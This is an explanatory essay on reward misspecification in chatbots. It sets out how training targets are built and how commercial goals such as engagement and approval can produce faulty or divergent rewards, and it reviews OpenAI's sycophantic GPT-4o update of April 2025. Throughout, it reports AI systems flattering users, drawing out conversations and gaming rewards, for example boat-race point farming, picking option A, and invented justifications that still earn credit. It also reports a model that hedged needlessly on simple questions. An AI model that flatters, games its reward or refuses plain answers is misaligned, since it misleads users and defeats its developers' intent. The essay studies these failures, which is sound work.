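# Commercial and political objectives as sources of reward misspecification in AI models

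## How a training target is set and how it can go wrong

Reward misspecification is a fault in which an AI model's training gives high scores to behaviour that does not deserve them. A standard example is a chatbot that flatters its users because flattery scored well during training. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, a term they use for both praise and agreement when these make a response less accurate or its advice less sound.

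A training target can go wrong for two broad reasons. The first is technical. The people who train a model may know what they want from it, but nobody can define "good advice" in a form that a computer can score, so they score something close to it. The second is that the model's owner, meaning the company, person or state body with the power to decide what it learns, may have other goals, such as approval from users, longer conversations, advertising income or obedience to a state's rules on content. A model can achieve these goals and still serve its users badly.

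The right explanation for a given case depends on who chose what during training, so it helps to know how a developer turns a neural network into a chatbot.

### From base model to chatbot

Training starts with pre-training, in which the developer feeds the network a very large body of text and adjusts it until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well. The result is a base model, which continues text and may therefore follow a question with another question. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, points out that such a model does not answer questions. The owner's choices during pre-training concern data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and had to choose which documents to keep, which duplicates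 to drop and which good pages to repeat. They used a further 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and general knowledge.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model to imitate good answers to a collection of requests. OpenAI uses "ideal responses" from human writers and existing models (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Somebody has to decide which responses are ideal, for instance whether a question about a banned book should get a summary or a refusal.

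In preference training, the model writes two answers to the same request and a rater picks the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on these pairs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first uses them to build a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead means that A should win about 88% of the time. The developer then trains the chatbot to raise its average r, minus a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. It predicts the verdicts of particular raters who worked under particular instructions.

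*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is open about whose judgments were used to train the model. OpenAI's researchers hired about 40 contractors to compare responses to requests from OpenAI's customers. The contractors agreed with one another on roughly 73% of comparisons, and most comparisons in the training data were judged by only one contractor. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. The instruction to reward epistemic humility seems to have backfired, as the researchers suspected it was partly why the model hedged on simple questions. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

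Some developers don't use human raters at this stage. For the Olmo 3 reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues took the "better" answer in each pair from a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family and the "worse" one from a much smaller Qwen model, and nobody compared the two. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an existing reward model from another group. An owner that borrows a reward model also adopts judgements about good answers that its own staff never made.

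The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. The Olmo 3 checker for mathematics compares the model's result with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For code, the developers ran test cases and tried two rewards, one equal to the share of tests the program passed and one given only if it passed them all. Open-ended conversation has no such checker, so they had another model grade each reply between 0 and 1. Even a reliable checker covers only part of what an owner may care about. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that such a checker rewards the final answer and ignores the steps before it, so a guess with an invented justification can receive as much reward as a sound derivation.

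Developers of commercial products often combine several rewards. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. It says the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. Some signals come from people using the product, such as thumbs-up clicks and choices between two answers.

Finally, the owner decides which candidate to release. OpenAI runs test sets on mathematics, coding and conversation, and its safety tests can block a launch. Staff experts also try the model by hand, in what the company calls "vibe checks". The company then gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These tests are part of the training target if that term covers everything that training and release decisions actually select for. Suppose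 a company trains ten candidates without rewarding engagement (how much people use a product, measured by daily users, return rate or length of conversation). If it then releases the candidate that keeps people talking longest, it has still selected for engagement.

### System prompts and filters

A company can also change what users see without changing the reward. A system prompt is text that the company places before every conversation, with instructions on matters such as tone or subjects to avoid. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, whereas learning from text in the prompt does not. An output filter is a separate program that inspects an answer and blocks or replaces it. Prompts are quick to edit. When the GPT-4o update of April 2025 proved sycophantic, OpenAI changed the system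 prompt on Sunday night and then, starting on Monday, took about 24 hours to restore the older model.

A tester who gets a refusal from a chatbot on a company's website cannot tell from the refusal alone whether training, the system prompt or a filter produced it. With an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, the tester can leave out the company's prompt and filter. Any refusals that remain come from training, though not necessarily from a reward, since supervised fine-tuning examples can also teach a model to refuse.

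### Faulty proxies and divergent goals

A reward can only be wrong relative to some standard, and Wang and colleagues use what the developer wants. They write r*(x, y) for the value developers actually place on answer y to request x, and r̃(x, y) for the score used in training. The reward is misspecified whenever r̃ does not rank the answers in the same order as r*. By this definition, a company that wants its users hooked and rewards its model for hooking them has specified its reward correctly. Calling that reward wrong requires judging it by the interests of users or the public instead.

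In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) use two short stories to distinguish failures of direct and social alignment. In both, a developer called Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, and the system increases political polarisation. The code and the training target could be identical in the two stories. In the first, Mark is dismayed, because he had specified too narrow a goal and never meant to affect anyone's politics. This is a failure of direct alignment, in which a system does not do what its operator wants. In the second, Mark learns of the polarisation and does not change course. This is a failure of social alignment, because the system does what he wants but harms other people.

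A training target can be a faulty proxy, which fails to express what the owner wants, or it can reflect a divergent goal, which the owner does want but which conflicts with the interests of users or the public. Ordinary incentives give reason to expect divergent goals. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) names the commercial objectives of corporations and the national priorities of states, and warns that such incentives may lead to systems that keep users engaged or dependent. OpenAI's researchers made a similar point about their customers in 2022, noting that a business might want a model that maximises time on its platform, even though its users may not want this.

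*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses traffic to illustrate three kinds of faulty proxy. A city that wants short commutes and low emissions may give one of these goals too little weight, which the paper calls misweighting. It may measure average speed instead of commuting time. Or it may monitor only the highways and push congestion into local streets. In the paper's simulation of a highway junction, larger models exploited the speed measure by stopping a car on the ramp, which kept traffic on the main road fast but left the car's passengers stuck. Five of the nine faulty rewards tested lowered performance by the true measure, but the other four did not, so a flawed reward does not necessarily cause harm.

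A model can also learn the wrong goal from a correct target. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe systems that competently pursue an undesired goal even though the specification was correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game where an agent is rewarded only for collecting a coin, which is always at the end of the level during training. When the researchers move the coin, the agent ignores it and runs to the end.

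Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, produced the same effect in language models. They trained models on multiple-choice mathematics in which every rewarded answer was correct and the correct answer was always option A. On a test with shuffled options, one small model chose A about 99% of the time and got roughly 26% right, close to chance. In roughly 29% of the test items, it reached the correct number in its written reasoning but still selected a wrong option, usually A. The same model got about 67% right after training on questions with shuffled options. The largest models in the same family mostly resisted the shortcut. The target was arguably faulty, since the reward could not distinguish solving the problem from picking A, and a more careful developer would have shuffled the options.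 Still, each individual score was correct, and nobody wanted to train a model to pick A.

### A worked example: candour against flattery

In a hypothetical case, a user shows a chatbot a poor business plan and asks for an opinion. One possible reply candidly explains why the plan will probably fail, and another is flattering. The developer scores replies on quality, as judged by experts, and on approval, meaning the predicted chance of a thumbs-up.

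| Reply | Quality | Approval | Total with equal weights | Total with approval weighted 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.65 |
| Flattering | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.75 |

Training favours the candid reply when the weights are equal, but the flattering one when approval has a weight of 1.5. If w is the weight on approval divided by the weight on quality, the flattering reply wins when 0.4 + 0.9w > 0.9 + 0.5w, or w > 1.25. The four scores are the same in both cases, and all of them may be accurate. Bad measurement can produce the same result. If the flattering reply charmed the experts into giving it more than 0.5 for quality, it would win even at equal weights.

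Developers do face decisions of this kind. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Meta chatbot, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on a third reward, which predicted whether users would react with a heart, was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward applied to its own set of requests, so the sums in the table do not carry over directly. In a live test, users gave 9.7% more hearts at the middle weight than at zero, and 28% more at the highest weight. Helpfulness scores fell more at the highest weight than at the middle one, while safety scores fell by similar amounts at both weights. Han and colleagues considered the middle setting a healthy balance, which is a judgement about how much helpfulness to give up for more hearts.

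To tell whether the weight of 1.5 in the invented example was a mistake or a choice, an outsider would need to know what the person who set it was trying to achieve. If that person believed that thumbs-up clicks track good advice, the belief was false and the result is a faulty proxy. If the aim was more clicks, because satisfied users renew their subscriptions, the weight worked as intended. The company's test results from before release would also help, since a company that finds the flattery in its own tests and releases the model anyway knew about the problem. Its conduct after release is weaker evidence, because a quick correction may repair an honest error or may reverse a deliberate policy that the press noticed. People within a company may also have different aims. For example, a researcher may raise the weight to improve the advice, while the manager who approves it cares about the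 return rate.

When a model trained on clicks learns to flatter its users, the cause may be the company's goal or its lack of a good way to measure what it wants. These causes can be separated by asking whether the flattery would remain if the company wanted something else, and whether it would remain if the company had better techniques. If the company wanted only good advice and used clicks for lack of a better measure, a better measure would remove the flattery. If it wanted the clicks themselves, better techniques could make the model flatter more effectively, and only a different goal would help. The two causes can also reinforce each other, because a company that profits from users' approval has little reason to pay for a measure that would reduce that approval.

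## What theory says about bad proxies and owners' goals

Some bad training targets need no commercial or political explanation, because nobody gains from the behaviour they produce. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes an agent that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing video game, using the points it earned as its reward. The agent scored highly by spinning in circles around targets on the course and did not finish the race, which was of no benefit to OpenAI.

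Researchers call this specification gaming, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. It illustrates Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Points reflect skill fairly well when players are trying to win the race, but poorly when a system is trained only to collect points.

The same thing can happen to a chatbot. Wang and colleagues explain that answers that score well early in training also tend to be better. Further training pushes the chatbot towards answers unlike most of those the reward model was trained on, and their scores depend more on superficial features such as length or an authoritative tone. When a sound derivation and an invented one earn the same score, training tends to favour whichever is easier to produce.

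### Why optimisation drains what the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this problem mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A designer's utility U rises with each of L attributes of the world. The attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point increasing one means reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designer cannot list everything that matters, so the machine receives a proxy that covers only J of the L attributes, and it raises that proxy as far as the resources allow.

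Their first theorem, which assumes nothing about anyone's motives, shows that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly without reducing its score and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that does count. That would increase the score, so the process would not have settled.

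Two attributes are enough to show the effect. Suppose a chatbot's owner cares equally about users' approval, A, and the soundness of the advice, B, so the owner's utility is U = A + B. Neither attribute can be negative, and the constraint A² + B² ≤ 100 represents users' limited attention. At first the chatbot gives sound advice but gets little approval, and the owner trains it on approval alone.

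| Stage of training | Approval (A) | Soundness (B) | Owner's utility (A + B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| Best point for the owner | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Further training | 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| Back to the starting utility | 9.8 | 2.0 | 11.8 |
| Highest possible approval | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

At the start of training, each extra point of approval lowers soundness by only about a fifth of a point, so the owner benefits. The loss per point grows as training continues. Past the optimum, each extra point of approval lowers soundness by more than a point, and at A = 9 by about two. Approval rises throughout, so an owner who watches only approval gets no warning.

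The loss in this example is small because soundness cannot fall below zero, which assumes that the worst advice is useless. Real advice can also do harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions under which utility eventually falls below any given level. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum value. Diminishing returns help create these conditions because further gains in the scored attributes are worth progressively less. When the conditions hold, the result does not depend on the training algorithm or on which attributes the designer included. They do not always hold, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that depleting an omitted attribute is not always a mistake. Pan and colleagues' simulations also included faulty rewards that did no harm.

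A proxy can also fail by slightly rewarding the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines proxies that reward an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards the real one. In its main example, the agent gets a large reward, M, for reaching the real goal, but must then wait a very long time in an ordinary state. Staying at the instrumental goal gives it M/20 at every step. If the wait lasted 1,000 steps and gave no reward, pursuing the real goal would yield only about M/1,000 per step, so the agent would get more reward by staying at the instrumental goal. The same may happen with chatbots. A user has to talk for a while to get good advice, but rewarding the conversation itself could teach the chatbot to delay that advice.

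Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a content recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers put revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The designers' utility rises at first, then levels off and falls, as it eventually does with every other pair of attributes. Although these designers value the community, their proxy looks much like one that a company interested mainly in revenue would write, because the things that earn money are often the easiest to count. The model measures loss by the designers' own utility, so the community's losses would not be counted if the designers did not value them.

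Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies, which can work together. The machine can leave the omitted attributes unchanged, or the designer can periodically revise the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. In the two-attribute example, the second remedy means rewarding approval until A reaches 7.1 and then stopping, whereas an owner who cared only about approval would continue to 10.

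### Incomplete contracts and unmeasured tasks

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to a contract. An ideal contract would state the pay for every action in every circumstance, but economists and legal scholars have long recognised that people can rarely write one. For example, a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

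Several reasons for gaps in contracts also apply to rewards. Designers cannot foresee every situation, and trying to foresee more takes time and money. Known training techniques cannot capture some things that matter, just as courts cannot verify some contract terms. Designers may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

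People cope with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. A worker paid for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase in her path, even if her contract does not mention vases. She knows that she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no law or custom to fill the gap, so it will ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to this problem will have to draw on norms outside the reward.

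Most of the reasons they list are technical, but cost also involves the owner's interests. Designers may deliberately decide not to put more effort into a reward, and that decision is likely to depend on who would be harmed by the resulting errors. A company that loses subscriptions over bad advice has a reason to fix its proxy. If only the users are harmed, the company has less reason, and an unintended fault may persist because it does not harm the people who could correct it.

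The economists Holmström and Milgrom considered in 1991 what an employer should do when it can measure only part of a job. In their example, as summarised by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores will spend more time on test preparation and less on harder-to-measure goals such as creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may therefore work better than a bonus, even though test scores are informative. Other economists give the example of a garage that pays mechanics per repair, which encourages them to mislead customers about what needs repairing.

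An AI developer may do better to weaken or remove the reward for something it can measure easily. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed if it is also to learn to accommodate other drivers. Similarly, a chatbot developer might give thumbs-up clicks a low weight even if they usually indicate a good answer. But this advice suits only an owner who values the unmeasured part of the job. A school that cared only about test scores would pay teachers a bonus for raising them. A heavy weight on clicks is therefore weak evidence of what an owner wants, since the owner may not know how much damage it does.

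When an agent's unmeasured decisions matter a great deal, economists have another solution, which is for the principal to sell the firm to the agent, who then bears the consequences of every decision. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this idea to a system that tags photographs on a social network. Besides accuracy, its reward could include the size of the network, advertising revenue, success in recruiting and keeping staff, and bad publicity. When Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas, the error offended widely shared values, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think it probably hurt the company on all these measures.

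This approach captures harms that also hurt the company, but not harms that users never notice. If people enjoy flattery and never find out that better advice was available, the company's results may improve. Even a complete account of a company's interests would leave out other people's interests wherever the two do not overlap.

### Whose goals the target should express

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, makes this conflict part of how he defines the value alignment problem. He starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who may not act in the principal's interest. If the principal knew everything the agent knew, a suitable contract could in theory make the agent behave well despite a conflict of interest, so the conflict alone does not create a principal-agent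 problem. An agent who shares the principal's aims can still go wrong when one of them lacks information.

Unlike an employee, an AI system does not arrive with interests of its own; its developers program its objective. LaCroix argues that a bad objective can be enough to cause misalignment, since nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. He describes three axes along which things can go wrong. The objectives axis concerns whether the formal target captures the principal's real goal. The information axis concerns how well people can observe and check the system. The principals axis concerns the different people with a stake in the system, including developers, companies and the people it affects. A system could be fully transparent and perform almost perfectly, yet still serve one group at the expense of another.

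A faulty proxy is a failure on the objectives axis, and a divergent goal is one on the principals axis. Failures also occur on the information axis, because an owner often cannot see whether its chatbot improved a user's life, and the user cannot see what the owner rewarded. These gaps make faulty proxies and divergent goals harder to find. LaCroix's example of predictive policing shows how the axes combine. Developers use biased arrest records as a proxy for crime, and the communities most affected have the least access to ways of correcting the system.

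LaCroix extends the economic concept of a principal to everyone a system affects. In economics, a principal is someone who delegates a task, and people in a heavily policed neighbourhood delegated nothing to the software. The wider definition makes it possible to ask for whom a system is aligned, but it cannot determine whose interests should come first. LaCroix treats that as a governance question for institutions to manage over time.

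Korinek and Balwit's main remedy for failures of direct alignment is more robust implementation. For failures of social alignment, they call for enforcing existing norms on developers and operators, and for designing new norms that apply directly to AI systems.

### How engagement can mislead a well-meaning owner

Platforms make money from engagement, so a target that rewards it may reflect a goal that diverges from users' interests. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that engagement could also mislead a platform that wanted only to make its users happy. Platforms infer what people want from what they do, but people often do things they would rather not. A guest who empties a bowl of potato chips may be hoping the host will move the bowl, and a kind host who refills it makes matters worse.

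Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who looks at a series of items, such as posts or videos, and has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the impulsive side goes straight to the next one with probability p, which they call the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each item while it remains interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Spending the time elsewhere is worth W per item. The model treats the reflective side's preferences as what the user really wants.

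A session has two phases. The reflective side stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of these brings a net benefit of v − W. The impulsive side may then prolong the session by an average of p/(1 − p) items, each of which wastes time worth W. Adding the phases together gives:

Expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected welfare is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. With W set at 1, the formulas give these results for some invented values:

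| Content | v | q | p | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish | 3 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| Drawn out, with less value per item | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Each change doubles session length. Holding real interest for longer also doubles the user's welfare, while moreish or drawn-out content halves it. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell these cases apart. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate drawn-out content with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that spread a simple answer over ten turns would have the same effect. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the content that maximises engagement can differ from the content that is best for users only if it is more moreish,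 or if it holds their interest for longer but gives less value per item.

Suppose the platform keeps making the content in the starting row more moreish. When p reaches 10/11, the average session lasts 15 items and the user's welfare is zero. If p rises any further, the user leaves the platform and engagement drops to zero. Engagement is therefore highest at the point where the user gets no benefit from the platform.

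Content that is more moreish can still be better. Suppose each item's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 3 + p. As p rises from 0 to 0.55, welfare rises from 10 to about 11.5 and sessions grow from 5 items to just over 6. Beyond that point, engagement keeps rising while welfare falls, until sessions last nearly 20 items and the user again gains nothing. Maximising engagement is close to ideal when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

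These results depend on strong assumptions. Users in the model can judge in advance whether a visit will be worthwhile, so their expected welfare never falls below zero. People who overestimate the benefit might keep returning and end up worse off. The model also treats content as a series of random draws, whereas a chatbot responds to what a particular person has just said. The model shows that good intentions can coexist with a harmful target, but not how often this happens.

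### What better techniques and better owners would change

A platform that wants happy users and a platform that wants long sessions will choose the same content if they can observe only session length. Suppose both then learn the true values of v, q and p. If value does not rise with moreishness, the platform that wants happy users removes the moreish content and accepts sessions of five items. The platform that wants long sessions can set p just below 10/11, which keeps its users for almost 15 items without driving them away. Better measurement therefore helps the first platform's users, but it hurts the second platform's users if that platform had previously been more cautious about moreish content.

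Even a well-meaning owner can end up optimising a bad proxy. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a browser plug-in that re-ranks a social feed for the user's benefit. The plug-in earns nothing from engagement, but if engagement data is all it has, it must still favour whatever the user engages with. A charity that trained a chatbot with only thumbs-up clicks as feedback would be in a similar position.

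Surveys could help such an owner. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether changes that increase engagement also increase reported satisfaction, or asking users how much of their time on the platform they regret. Because surveys produce far less data than clicks, they propose using them to find out when engagement is a reliable guide, not as the main target. A company that learned of a gap between engagement and satisfaction and carried on could no longer blame the proxy, just as a company that found flattery in tests before release could not. A company that never runs the survey may not be interested in the answer, or may not have thought of running one.

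Owners might reply that competition decides these matters for them. One version of this argument is that competition protects users, because a company that serves them badly will lose them. Economic theory partly supports this. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain, perfectly competitive and complete markets produce an outcome where nobody can gain without someone else losing. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues can represent a better rival as a rise in W, the value of the user's alternative. If W rises from 1 to 2 in the starting row, the longest average session that a platform can achieve through moreishness falls from 15 items to 7.5.

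But the market theorem assumes that all information is common knowledge and that effects on third parties can be traded. Neither assumption fits chatbot advice. Users who cannot tell sound advice from flattery will not switch companies for better advice, and a user's friend who is harmed by the advice has no part in the transaction.

In the opposite version, competition forces companies to treat their users badly. If people choose a chatbot by how pleasant it feels, a company that trains its chatbot to be candid may lose them to a more flattering rival, whatever its managers would prefer. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that usage-based pricing and retention targets create such incentives by rewarding continued interaction even when users would be better off with less. They do not measure how strongly these incentives constrain a company, so they do not show that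 it has no choice.

If competition left companies no choice, changing one owner's mind would achieve little, because its rivals would take its users. Better techniques would not help much either, since every company would use them to keep its customers. The target would still reflect a divergent goal, because it would express what the company was trying to do. The remedy would have to be a rule for all competitors, which is close to what Korinek and Balwit recommend for conflicts between private and social goals.

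### Training for well-being

Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer at least one widely accessible chatbot mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. A single company could do this. Users would opt in, and could choose whether the chatbot should carry out requests, think a problem through with them, or challenge them. Providers could still train the ordinary mode on immediate preferences, which Anderson and colleagues accept as a reasonable objective for work such as coding and summarising.

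One example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Replying that the other person is probably just busy may be reasonable each time, but over several weeks such replies can delay an honest look at the situation. Rating each reply separately would not penalise them. Training on later outcomes raises the credit-assignment problem. When someone feels better or worse a month later, it is hard to tell which of many replies contributed, or whether the chatbot had any effect.

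Anderson and colleagues suggest several kinds of training signal. The cheapest would score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping a person tolerate uncertainty or giving emotional support without endorsing a doubtful belief. A more expensive method would train a second model to predict the outcome from part of a conversation. The most expensive would collect outcomes over time and rate whole conversations higher if they led to less regret or greater clarity. For research studies, they also recommend established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

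All of these are still proxies. Anderson and colleagues say that researchers would have to check the psychological features against outcomes that matter. A model that predicts outcomes could fail like any other reward model once training pushes a chatbot towards unfamiliar replies. Even reported regret can be gamed, since a chatbot could reduce it by flattering people into believing that they had chosen well. Kleinberg and colleagues point out a similar problem with regretted time on a platform, which falls to zero if users stay away altogether.

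One objection to the proposal is that follow-up surveys may be sparse and biased, and collecting them could lead to intrusive monitoring. Anderson and colleagues answer that companies should ask for consent and collect as little as possible, and that today's proxies already influence people's lives without any audit. Another objection is that a company would be imposing its own idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues would let users override the chatbot or leave the mode, but they concede that default settings and labels would still steer people.

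A company that makes money from usage may have little reason to offer a mode that could reduce usage. Anderson and colleagues therefore also ask providers to disclose what each mode is optimised for, whether engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. Auditors could then compare a chatbot's behaviour with its owner's stated objective, but they would still need internal records to check whether the statement was true.

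## User approval as a training signal at OpenAI: records and reporting

Companies seldom release such records. OpenAI came closer than most in 2025, when it published two explanations of why an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, had led the model to flatter users. Newspapers later interviewed people who had worked on the model. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in *The New York Times*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs.

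### Return rates and user preferences before the update

OpenAI began as a research organisation that did not measure its success by how many people used its products. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this changed in early 2023, when the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot. Some colleagues objected because they judged their work by how impressive it was and did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure.

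A spokeswoman told the *Times* that OpenAI aims for "healthy engagement" and watches return rates because people come back to a product they find useful. Return rates are also closely tied to subscription income, so a company would have reason to watch them whether it cared about usefulness or only about money.

Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, points out that more time spent on ChatGPT raises OpenAI's costs, although the company must still protect its large user base. A subscriber on a fixed monthly fee who asks a few questions a day costs less to serve than one who talks for hours. OpenAI therefore has a clearer financial reason to want people to return and keep paying than to want long conversations.

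OpenAI also used users' preferences in training. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), in *The Wall Street Journal*, described an internal shift away from professional evaluations of the chatbot's answers and towards one-click feedback from users. The shift greatly increased the number of daily users shown on internal dashboards, an increase that one person who had worked on the model called a "'wow' bump". According to a later *Journal* article, published by To Vima in February 2026, researchers showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers to the users' questions, then trained updates to GPT-4o on the answers the users chose.

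Low (2025) reposted a longer text of the December article on his blog as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. This version gives the method's internal name, "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. The repost is not a licensed copy, so details found only there are less certain than the rest.

LUPO was preference training with ChatGPT users as the raters instead of hired contractors. The contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT followed written instructions and could ask the researchers about hard cases. ChatGPT users choose by whatever standard they like, and often they asked the question because they did not know the answer. Their choices are good evidence of which answer they liked, but weaker evidence of which one was correct.

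According to the text on Low's blog, early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. They did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for one. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe. The success on LM Arena could not settle that concern, because the site, much like the training, rewards the answers people prefer in side-by-side comparisons, and a model that had learned to charm people would do well on both.

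### How the April 2025 update went wrong

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. It also introduced a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In its post of 2 May, OpenAI said this reward is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not say what the primary signal was or how heavily it weighted any reward.

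A reward can lose influence in this way even if nobody lowers its weight. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial by itself, and its engineers often test adjustments separately before combining them, which can conceal a problem. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary reward puts a candid reply 0.3 points ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the balance 0.12 points towards flattery. The candid reply still leads by 0.18 with any one change and by 0.06 with any two, but with all three the flattering reply leads by 0.06. Tests would reveal the fault only if they checked the combined model for flattery.

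Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the OpenAI teams that examined the update concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. In its public explanation, OpenAI was more tentative and partly blamed the other changes. It said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

User approval was probably part of the training before April 2025, though both explanations could suggest that it was first used then. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of how the company teaches its models. The *Journal*'s sources also say that earlier versions were trained on users' choices. The reward added in April may therefore have increased an existing reliance on approval. This fits with a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said soon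 after the release that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic.

### What the tests found before release

Engineers made many versions of the April update, each in a slightly different way. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, then compared them in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users. A version known internally as HH was the clear winner. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

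The offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, had also gone well. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so a model that praised a bad plan could pass every test. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harms by malicious users.

OpenAI wrote that the model's behaviour had "felt" slightly off to some of the expert testers, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during the internal hands-on tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member told them that the team had found HH off, and they report that it was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

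These accounts might be compatible if the discussion on Slack never became a formal test result. The difference still matters because it affects whether managers were weighing only a vague unease among experts against two sets of good numbers, or knew what kind of risk they were taking because the team had named the problem. The published evidence suggests some specific knowledge, since OpenAI acknowledged that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while.

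OpenAI released the update, HH, because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Vocal users complained at once. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH, and it returned users to GG, a version from late March.

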